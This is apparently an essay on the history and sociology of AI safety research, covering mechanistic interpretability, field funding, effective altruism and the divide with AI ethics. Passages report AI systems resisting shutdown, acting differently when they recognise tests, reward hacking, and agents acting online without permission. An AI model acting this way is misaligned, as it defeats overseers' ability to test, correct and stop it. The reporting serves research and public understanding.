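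MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, has paired newcomers with experienced researchers since 2021. Saphra and Wiegreffe call it a key entry point for people from outside machine learning. Nanda's team at DeepMind supervised several of its projects. In one, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were studying why language models make up facts when they found autoencoder features that seemed to show whether a model recognised a name. Altering these features could make the model invent an answer instead of responding "I don't know", or respond "I don't know" to a simple question.

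Members of the community shared their findings mostly on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack groups, and at invitation-only workshops. At some universities, student societies discussed interpretability and existential risk over free meals. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the community rarely published in academic venues until mid-2023. Some people in AI safety argued against publishing because a better understanding of models might help others build more capable ones. MIRI had kept its research private for the same reason. Posting on forums was quick and required no academic position, but researchers who did not read the forums never saw the results. In 2024, the community held its first workshop at a major academic conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

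### A network that adds by rotation

One early result shows that newcomers needed little equipment. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a transformer with one layer, four attention heads, 512 neurons and fewer than 250,000 weights. Nanda, who did most of the work, and Tom Lieberum, who found the first clue, were independent researchers at the time. They published the code in a notebook that anyone could run in a web browser.

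The network's task was addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours instead of 12, so 100 plus 20 is 7. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but failed on most of the others, so it had evidently memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, it abruptly began to get nearly all the other pairs right. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy "grokking".

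The network received each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 8 comes after 7. Nanda found that it had learned to place the numbers on a circle and add them by rotation:

1. It represents the number *a* by the cosine and sine of an angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. It does the same for *b*.
2. It combines the two angles with identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*).
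3. It gives every possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The score is highest, at 1, when *c* is correct, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.
4. It does this with five frequencies at once (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores.

A single frequency would leave the right answer barely ahead of some wrong ones. If all five frequencies counted equally, the scores would be:

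| Possible answer | Score from frequency 14 alone | Total from all five |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| One too high | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| Eight too high | 0.998 | 1.40 |

At frequency 14, eight steps rotate the angle by almost exactly a whole number of turns, so an answer that is eight too high looks nearly correct, but the other frequencies rule it out.

Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation in several ways. They first looked for regular waves in the network's weights and activations. They found that the codes for the input numbers used only six of 56 possible frequencies, and that the later parts of the network used only five of those. Next, they found that the formula in step 3 accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's final scores. They then examined the neurons one by one and found that 433 of the 512 mostly followed a simple formula with a single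 frequency.

The last check was to interfere with the network. Replacing the output of those 433 neurons with the values their formulas predicted raised the network's loss by only 3 per cent, and it made no more mistakes than before. Deleting everything except the five frequencies from the final scores reduced the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest had been slightly harmful. Deleting the parts of the neurons' output that carry the five frequencies made the network do worse than random guessing. These results are stronger evidence than the waves alone, because a pattern in the activations might have had no effect on the answers.

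They also used the explanation to study the sudden jump. In saved copies of the network, they found that it had started to build the rotation method after about 1,400 passes, long before its results on new pairs improved. For thousands of passes it had both this method and its memorised answers. Training included weight decay, which constantly pushes weights towards zero. Memorising requires larger weights than rotation, so weight decay eventually removed the memorised answers, and the results jumped only after that.

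This matters for safety because large models sometimes gain abilities abruptly, and developers would like advance warning. But Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to look for only because they had already studied the fully trained network, and they acknowledged that they could not have predicted when the jump would happen.

Other researchers could build on the result with few resources. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended it from addition to other operations, such as reordering a list. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews later studies in which changing the training settings led networks to learn different circuits for the same addition task. These differences are evidence against the strong form of Olah's universality claim, although the paper looks for a more abstract algorithm that the circuits share.

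Multiplication seemed messier because networks that had learned it appeared to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), from the mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML 2026 in Seoul, attributes this to how researchers had analysed the networks. The network uses logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for instance, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, their product is the fifth power, which is 5. (In ordinary arithmetic 2 × 6 is 12, which is 5 more than 7.) Once researchers looked for waves in the logarithms instead of the numbers, they found only a few frequencies. They could use centuries of mathematics to find the right analysis, but nobody has anything similar for most of what a language model does.

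### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

As more people joined, the word Olah had chosen for reverse-engineering a network from its weights became harder to define. Saphra and Wiegreffe found researchers using it in four ways:

| Meaning | What counts as mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that explains a network's behaviour by causal mechanisms inside it |
| Broad technical | Any research on a network's internals |
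| Narrow cultural | Research by people from the mechanistic interpretability community |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models |

Suppose a linguist shows that a simple program can tell from a model's activations whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Her study meets the broad technical definition of mechanistic interpretability but not the narrow one, because she does not test whether the model uses this information. It also meets the broad cultural definition, because it is about interpretability, but not the narrow one if she has no connection to the community. Some researchers want a definition stricter than any of these, under which an explanation must cover every step from input to output. Even the explanation of induction heads would not meet it, because nobody has explained how a model recognises that a text contains a repeating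 pattern.

In his 2022 guide, Nanda wrote that the field "feels distinct" because of its culture and its "research taste", without trying to define it strictly. Jacob Andreas, a language researcher whose post Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, suspected that the difference was mainly "the authors' social network". Both descriptions distinguish the field by its people rather than its methods.

### The researchers who were already there

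When Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, it marked a real difference from the saliency maps then common in image research. In language research, however, people working on natural language processing (the branch of computer science concerned with human language) had been examining what networks learn about grammar and meaning since about 2016. In 2018 they started a workshop, BlackboxNLP, which quickly became one of the most popular at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The ACL added an interpretability track to its main conference in 2020.

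These researchers had already used many of the methods that the newcomers adopted. Their main tool was the probe, which they trained to read properties such as a word's part of speech from a network's activations. By 2019 they had also found that badly designed probes could mislead them, because such probes seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained network's representations. Years later, researchers working on sparse autoencoders ran into much the same problem when they tried their method on transformers with random weights.

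Activation patching was also older than many newcomers realised. Nanda's guide credited it to ROME, a 2022 paper on editing the facts a model has learned, but groups led by Jesse Vig and Atticus Geiger had published the technique in 2020. The guide also counted activation patching as mechanistic interpretability, but not the ROME paper, which used it.

The complaints became public in 2023. Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, welcomed a new paper on controlling language models through their internal representations but regretted that it ignored about five years of earlier work. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the paper, later became a leading critic of mechanistic interpretability, so the complaint was about AI safety researchers in general.

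Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the older field and tell the story largely from its side, but they acknowledge that some of the newer work was original. For example, earlier researchers had described what single attention heads do, whereas the research on induction heads explained how two heads work together. They also suggest that newcomers may have mistaken the language researchers' absence from the forums for a lack of interest, when many of those researchers did not know the new community existed.

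On a panel at BlackboxNLP in 2023, Nanda conceded that his community had begun to publish at general machine-learning conferences but not at the specialised ones where language researchers worked on the same questions. One obstacle was that the ACL restricted posting papers online before review, a policy it has since dropped. This reasonably explains where people published, but not why newcomers failed to cite earlier papers that anyone could read, so the complaint seems justified. The newcomers could also have learned about the pitfalls of probing from those papers.

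The two groups have since moved closer together, partly because the newer one attracted students and grants. Many language researchers began to call their own work mechanistic. The organisers of the 2024 ICML workshop included Nanda and his co-author Lawrence Chan, as well as Geiger and Mor Geva from the older field. Geiger also worked with Sharkey, Chughtai and others on a 2025 review of open problems in mechanistic interpretability.

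### Whether it deserved so many people

Saphra and Wiegreffe warned in 2024 that people worried about AI catastrophe might lose faith in mechanistic interpretability and stop funding it. Some already had doubts. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who teaches AI safety, recalled that someone asked him what the point of the subject was after he had presented it, and he had no good answer. He thought feature visualizations were pretty, but he had never seen anyone in industry use saliency maps.

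Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, went further. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) answered Amodei's call for more work on the subject by proposing that the field get less money and fewer people. They argued that neural networks are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind takes up about a paragraph. If an explanation that short were accurate, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A summary must therefore leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

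In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott also listed methods that had disappointed, and called the returns on all this work "roughly nonexistent". In 2021 researchers had found sentences that strongly activated one neuron in the language model BERT and seemed to share a theme, but the theme disappeared when they used a different collection of texts. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, did one narrow task, but the team's explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

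The argument about size is a good reason to doubt that anyone will ever understand a whole model in detail. It is less convincing against more modest aims. An inspector might need to know only whether a model is lying, and biologists aren't expected to summarize the whole human body in a paragraph. Hendrycks also prefers an alternative he helped develop, representation engineering, which finds patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty and then strengthens or weakens them. This method also looks inside models and counts as mechanistic interpretability under the broad technical definition, so his objection is to starting from neurons and circuits.

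Christopher Potts, the Stanford linguist whose students had found simple methods better than autoencoders at steering, defended the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He gave examples of interpretability leading to better AI. The discovery of induction heads, for instance, had helped engineers improve a rival to the transformer. His examples counter the claim that the research is useless, but they offer little reassurance to people who worry about capable AI, because most of the examples improved models' performance rather than their safety.

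### DeepMind's change of strategy

In September 2025, Nanda told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that he no longer saw a way to reach the original goal of a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. In December, his team at DeepMind announced that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders and measuring how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations. The reconstructions became more accurate, but nobody knew how accurate they had to be to be useful. The team learned much more by trying the autoencoders on practical problems, where simpler methods often did better.

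It now starts each project with a proxy task, a practical test of progress towards a safety goal. It tries the simplest methods first, even if they do not involve looking inside the model. Researchers may also follow their curiosity, but usually for about two weeks before they must show that an idea predicts or changes something.

The DeepMind team's main example came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misbehaviour had fallen to zero because it often recognised that it was being tested. Researchers compared its activations on two contrasting prompts and used the difference to suppress this recognition, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders had done no better than this much simpler method. DeepMind's team acknowledged that the change to the activations might itself have caused the misbehaviour, but thought this unlikely.

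Researchers investigated another case by reading a model's written reasoning, without looking inside the model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems when it learned that the computer would shut it down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. In its reasoning, the model seemed confused about which instruction came first, although its behavior resembled the self-protection that Omohundro had predicted. When the researchers told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. Another research group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's programming models occasionally resisted even after being told this.

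The method worked here because the model wrote down its reasons and did not conceal them. A model that concealed its aims would be much harder to catch this way, and concern about such models was why many people had originally wanted interpretability. The team accepts that autoencoders are still useful for finding things nobody has thought to look for. It also says that its new programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability, and that it does not care what people call the programme.

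A comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is evidently by Hendrycks, since it cites his papers as the writer's own. The commenter thanks Nanda for changing course in public when most people do so quietly, but calls the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blames a "genius worship culture" around Olah.

Others thought DeepMind had given up too early. Within days Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that researchers kept finding simpler and more accurate circuits, and that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what has gone wrong. Richard, a commenter on DeepMind's post, objected more generally that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and would have achieved less if they had worked only on plans likely to produce results within ten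 years. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from modest improvements.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) raises the more practical objection that if interpretability has to beat simpler methods on every task, only research that improves a score will survive, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. DeepMind's team had partly anticipated this, since it counts a successful prediction about a model's behaviour as a proxy task. The modular-addition study would pass that test, because its formulas predicted what 433 neurons would do. But the team now holds work on such small networks to a higher standard, because the networks are so unlike the models people worry about.

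The two sides disagree more about what new researchers should work on than about the science. DeepMind's team does not rule out that the ambitious approach will succeed, and wants some people to continue with it. But it thinks too many researchers choose it because they enjoy it, though it admits this is hard to measure. The team also gives particular weight to the possibility that very powerful AI will arrive within two to five years, which would leave little time for research that has no early use. Someone who expects progress to take decades has less reason to hurry, but the team thinks frequent practical tests would speed up the research even then.

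## How large the field was, who paid for it and what outside observers made of it

The argument about what new interpretability researchers should work on mattered partly because AI safety had so few people. A detailed headcount in 2025 found the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers worldwide. A few donors in the effective altruism movement provided much of their funding. By then, sociologists and computer scientists had also begun to study the field itself.

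### Money, papers and people

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates what organisations spent on reducing existential risk from superintelligence:

| Year | Estimated spending | Where the money went |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Almost all to MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | Growth at MIRI, and the first researchers in companies |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | The Future of Life Institute's grants, and hiring at DeepMind |
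| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million | New university centres |

The estimate counts money in the year when researchers spent it, because universities could take months to pass on a grant. The company figures are very rough. The author asked people inside and outside the companies how much time researchers spent on safety, and assumed that each full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year. If someone who had cost a non-profit $30,000 moved to DeepMind, the total would rise by $270,000, even if their work stayed the same. Several important researchers did move to companies, so the amount of research probably grew more slowly than the spending. The figures also leave out computer scientists who worked on related problems, such as verification, for reasons other than AI safety.

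By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some programme on AI safety, but even the largest groups were small. MIRI had seven research fellows at the end of the year, and DeepMind probably had three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had just joined.

The field looks much larger when measured by publications. For *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three databases for papers from 1985 to 2019, adjusting their search terms until about 90 per cent of the results they sampled were relevant. They found a large increase in research since 2015, most of it on interpretability. But they also counted papers on fairness, privacy and AI ethics. The journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, with 249, and common keywords included decision trees and fuzzy systems, methods for ordinary software. Reward hacking and "interruptibility", or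 whether people can safely stop a system, received much less attention. Most of the growth therefore came from subjects that had little to do with Bostrom's or MIRI's concerns.

The same search missed much of the work that did concern them. Juric and colleagues pointed out that many ideas in AI safety appeared only in blog posts and their comments, and that MIRI had stopped publishing most of its research. They thought this made people more likely to reinvent one another's ideas, as interpretability researchers and language researchers later did.

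In 2022 Stephen McAleese estimated that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 100 on other parts of the subject, such as policy. His *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* puts these figures at about 600 and 500. He used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then looked at their websites to estimate how many people worked on safety. The number of technical workers grew slowly until about 2020 and much faster afterwards, and a curve fitted to the whole period since 2010 rises by 21 per cent a year. Working back along that curve from his exact figure of 620 gives about 350 people in 2022, compared with his earlier estimate of 300. Some of the apparent growth since then probably comes from organisations that his first count missed.

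The largest entries on his two lists are public bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office, with 50 technical staff each. Neither existed before 2023. He estimates that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have 85 technical safety staff altogether, about one in seven of the total.

Readers of the analysis pointed to both overcounting and undercounting. One, who worked on technical safety at a university, objected that McAleese's count of people at AI safety organisations left out academics who do similar work under another name, and thought he had missed several Chinese institutes. Another, who worked at a Cambridge centre that McAleese had listed with 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The technical list also includes Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. The total is a fair guide to the size of the community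 that calls its work AI safety, but is probably too low as a count of everyone who does such work.

### Effective altruism's money and advice

Effective altruism first became known for supporting cheap ways of saving lives, such as mosquito nets against malaria. Many of its members were drawn to AI risk because it might affect everyone and hardly anyone was working on it. In 2016 a grant of $1 million would have increased the field's estimated spending by about 15 per cent. Some members were also longtermists, who believe that improving the distant future is one of the most important moral aims. They considered extinction far worse than other disasters because it would mean the loss of all future generations.

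Open Philanthropy, whose money came mostly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, became the field's largest donor. It funded MIRI, Russell's centre at Berkeley and OpenAI, among others, and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reported in December 2025 that the donor had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI". That is over $100 million a year, or roughly 15 times what the entire field spent in 2016, although the recent figure also covers policy work and journalism.

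The movement also supplied people, partly through 80,000 Hours, which offers career advice through articles, a podcast and a job board. According to Longterm Wiki's *80,000 Hours*, the organisation has prioritised AI safety since 2016 and says that more than 3,000 people have significantly changed their career plans. The figure doesn't show how many would have done so without its advice. The wiki also says that Coefficient Giving provides 80 per cent of the organisation's funding. If that is right, one donor paid for much of the advice that sent people into AI safety and also supported many of the organisations that employed them. A small group of donors with similar views funded MATS and other training programmes.

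In 2022 the field briefly seemed likely to gain a second very large donor in Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who was then a billionaire and a prominent supporter of effective altruism. His company's charitable arm started the FTX Future Fund, which gave grants to research groups, individuals and media projects, many of them connected with effective altruism or longtermism. FTX went bankrupt that November, and the fund dissolved less than a year after it started. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* notes that a court convicted Bankman-Fried in 2023 of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy for misusing customers' and investors' money, and that he is serving a 25-year sentence.

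The field kept growing after the collapse. McAleese's figures keep rising after 2022, and those for policy work rise faster from about 2023, when governments began setting up their own institutes. The damage to effective altruism's reputation may have lasted longer, though the movement also had political opponents for other reasons. In September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about superintelligence, the US Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism".

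### An "epistemic community"

In 2024 the online journal *First Monday* published a special issue on AI and power. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes the issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, as arguing that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications. The issue included a study of AI safety by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy.

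Ahmed and her colleagues describe the people who work on AI safety as an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. Their study is qualitative. A summary from Princeton CITP lists the four kinds of activity they examined:

- web forums and career advice
- forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive
- research papers on AI safety
- competitions with prizes for good ideas or arguments

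They argue that these activities reinforce one another. In their hypothetical example, a computer science student joins a university society, reads *Superintelligence* and follows the forums, then takes a job at an AI company and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. Funding can have a similar effect. A donor persuaded by a forecast that powerful AI will arrive soon may offer a prize, and the winner may become a researcher and take part in the next forecast.

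The study explains well how members of a small group came to influence companies and governments by taking their shared assumptions into new jobs. But other sciences also have training schemes, prizes and beliefs that newcomers absorb. AI safety was unusual in how few donors and institutions supported all of these. A description of how people came to believe something also cannot show that they are wrong. Ahmed and her colleagues make the more limited claim that outsiders need to understand the community to judge what it says.

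The study's account also fits some parts of the field better than others. Probably few people at the European AI Office came to AI safety through a web forum, and the study does not estimate how many AI safety researchers belong to the community it describes.

### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

Other studies measured how much AI safety researchers work with AI ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. They started with 102,329 conference papers and filtered them with 216 keywords and a language model. Of the papers they kept, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both.

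They then drew a network that linked any two authors who had written a paper together. Their main result is easier to picture as a ratio. Their separate figures for the two fields imply that for every 100 collaborations between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, there were about 277 between two safety researchers and 214 between two ethics researchers:

(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 0.83

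This calculation has no category for people who work in both fields, yet 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors in the network had work that matched both sets of keywords. The main result therefore seems either to leave these authors out or to assign each to one field, and both methods would hide much of the overlap.

Roytburg and Miller also tested whether the separation might be due to chance. They kept the network as it was but shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the authors:

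| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of safety and ethics authors linked within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Shortest links between the fields that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| The same for the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |

The first row is good evidence that the fields are further apart than they would be by chance, though only modestly. The other two rows are weaker evidence that contact between the fields depends on a dangerously small number of people, because a few authors link most of the network however people are labeled, and the real labels make this only slightly more pronounced.

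Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined how AI ethics and AI safety papers discuss each other's field. They took 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. Safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, a gap that *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) had noted five years earlier. For safety, they instead added papers from the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers to an existing collection, for a total of 1,780. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how much it engaged with the other field, and again on how much it combined the two fields' concerns.

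They classed 95.4 per cent of the papers as "disengaged". Of the remaining 163, 72 acknowledged the other field but kept to a separate agenda, 59 tried to connect the two, and 32 attacked the other side. Attacks were more common in ethics papers, while the other two approaches were more common in safety papers.

The first figure shows that open discussion between the fields is rare, but not how many researchers avoid it on purpose. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but a paper gets the lowest score for engagement if it never mentions the other field. A paper on how to detect errors in X-ray software might get that score without anyone having refused to discuss anything.

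For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, mostly attendees of a conference for both fields. Nearly everyone agreed that studies of how AI affects people produce useful evidence, but technical researchers tended to value such studies less and to work less often with other disciplines. The real divide may be wider, because people with no interest in the other field are less likely to attend a joint conference. About 71 per cent of those surveyed worked at universities, so the results are less informative about researchers in companies.

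### Insularity and its causes

Critics worry that people in such a small community will miss one another's mistakes. Transformer uses the example of METR, which tests advanced AI models. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. METR has hired people from AI companies, Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. Christiano later joined the US government's centre for AI standards, and his wife is a senior adviser on AI at Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, which his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped to found.

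None of this shows that anyone acted improperly, and Transformer's sources thought that people generally handled such conflicts in good faith. The greater danger is that people in the field share assumptions nobody thinks to question. In 2025 a group of researchers compared work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with studies from 50 years earlier of language in apes. They thought the ape researchers had let their hopes influence what they saw. They warned that safety researchers who already expected AI to go rogue might read too much into odd behaviour, especially since a small group of people, often writing together, produced most of the papers.

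Defenders of the community reply that it did not choose to be isolated. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics considered the subject "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who had criticised interpretability researchers for ignoring earlier work, compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". American government agencies had little interest in paying for such research, so many researchers had to rely on donors who already shared their concerns.

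This is a good explanation of how the isolation began, and the history of Bostrom's institute at Oxford supports it. It is a weaker reason for the isolation to continue. Saphra says universities now have no trouble finding students for the subject, and applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years.

In 2023 Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in peer-reviewed venues. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, gives a better reason, which is that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. He compares this to three years in other fields. Other machine-learning researchers also post their papers online before review for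 this reason, so AI safety is less unusual here than it looks. But the need for speed does not justify leaving results unchecked after they are posted.

Working at an AI company creates a different problem, because the employer can influence what its researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff read papers before release. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look, and some researchers avoided projects they expected the company to block. Another former employee said that OpenAI demanded far less evidence for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its dangers.

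Researchers who work with companies can answer that the most capable models are private, so nobody can study them closely without permission. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, depended on OpenAI for access. This dependence supports the case for working with companies, but it also shows how much control a company keeps over an investigation into its own conduct.

### Whose harms count

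Critics from AI ethics object most strongly to what the field chooses to study. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left the company in 2020 in a dispute over a paper she had written on the faults of large language models. In 2024 she and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in the same journal as Ahmed that AI safety has its roots in a second wave of eugenics. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which examines how AI safety treats racism against black people, summarises their argument. Gebru and Torres connect leading people and organisations in AI safety with seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they call the "TESCREAL bundle" after the movements' initials.

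Some of these connections are real, such as the one with extropianism, which is also part of the bundle. But an idea's origin does not determine whether it is true, and Wiener published the main worry in 1960 without belonging to any of these groups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn against assuming that everyone in AI safety is a committed longtermist. Many people in the field expect superintelligence within a decade or so, and fear of dying in a catastrophe is reason enough to want to prevent it, whatever they believe about distant generations.

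The criticism is more persuasive when it concerns who makes decisions. Several AI companies have published frameworks that state which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. *Whose Safety?* objects that companies write these documents themselves, without democratic debate or consultation with the communities that AI affects. A framework about bioweapons and loss of control may then give discrimination lower priority without the agreement of the people who suffer it.

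The related claim that AI safety draws money and attention away from present harms is harder to test. Much of the field's money came from donors who wanted to prevent catastrophes and would not necessarily have funded research on biased software instead. Roytburg and Miller also found slightly more papers purely on ethics than purely on safety, so research on ethics has not disappeared. The claim is stronger for politicians' attention, which is scarcer than donors' money.

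Safety researchers can also point out that some of their early warnings have come true. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which AI agents had gone online without permission and done things nobody had approved. Reward hacking, models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and models that interfere with a shutdown were once thought experiments, but by then all had been observed. This evidence makes it much harder to dismiss the subject as speculation, though it does not establish that a superintelligence would cause human extinction. Ethics researchers can equally claim that events have confirmed their warnings about biased systems and careless companies.

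The attack on Hugging Face fits both accounts. A safety researcher can describe it as reward hacking by agents that nobody could contain, and an ethics researcher as a company running a risky test that harmed people who had not consented to it. Preventing another attack would require both better containment methods and rules about who may run such tests.

### Proposed remedies

Roytburg and Miller recommend tests that both AI safety and AI ethics researchers would use. For example, a test might require a language model to resist attempts to make it misbehave while also treating different groups of people fairly. They also recommend joint conference sessions with reviewers from both fields. They suggest that ethics researchers use mechanistic interpretability to study how biased systems reach their decisions.

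Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, makes the more demanding proposal that AI safety should have stricter standards of evidence than the rest of AI. Safety researchers have to show that a system will not do something, whereas most AI researchers try to show that a system can do a task. A success rate of 99.9 per cent would be excellent for showing that a system can do a task, but a system that avoided harmful behaviour at the same rate would still fail 1,000 times in a million uses. A model might also behave well only because it had recognised the test.

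Navaie proposes a code of eight principles. Researchers should state their hypotheses in advance, publish their failures, and release their data and programs unless this would be dangerous. They should match the strength of each claim to the evidence and keep a list of what they do not know. For any major claim about safety, they should commission at least one independent team to try to disprove it.

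Navaie read ten papers on AI safety as a first test of current practice. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, and four reported how a system performed in the worst case or under attack. None cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample was very small, and Navaie was the only judge. But if half of all safety papers had such a check, the chance of finding none in ten would be about one in a thousand. By a standard calculation, the true share is probably below 28 per cent.

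The code would make it easier for others to check researchers' claims, but it would not certify that any AI system is safe. Complying would also be difficult, because an independent team would often need access to a company's private models, and a laboratory that adopted the code alone would publish more slowly than its competitors. Navaie therefore designed the scoring rules for conferences and funders as well as laboratories. The field's dependence on a few donors could help. If Coefficient Giving made independent checks a condition of its grants and paid for them, much of the field would have to comply.
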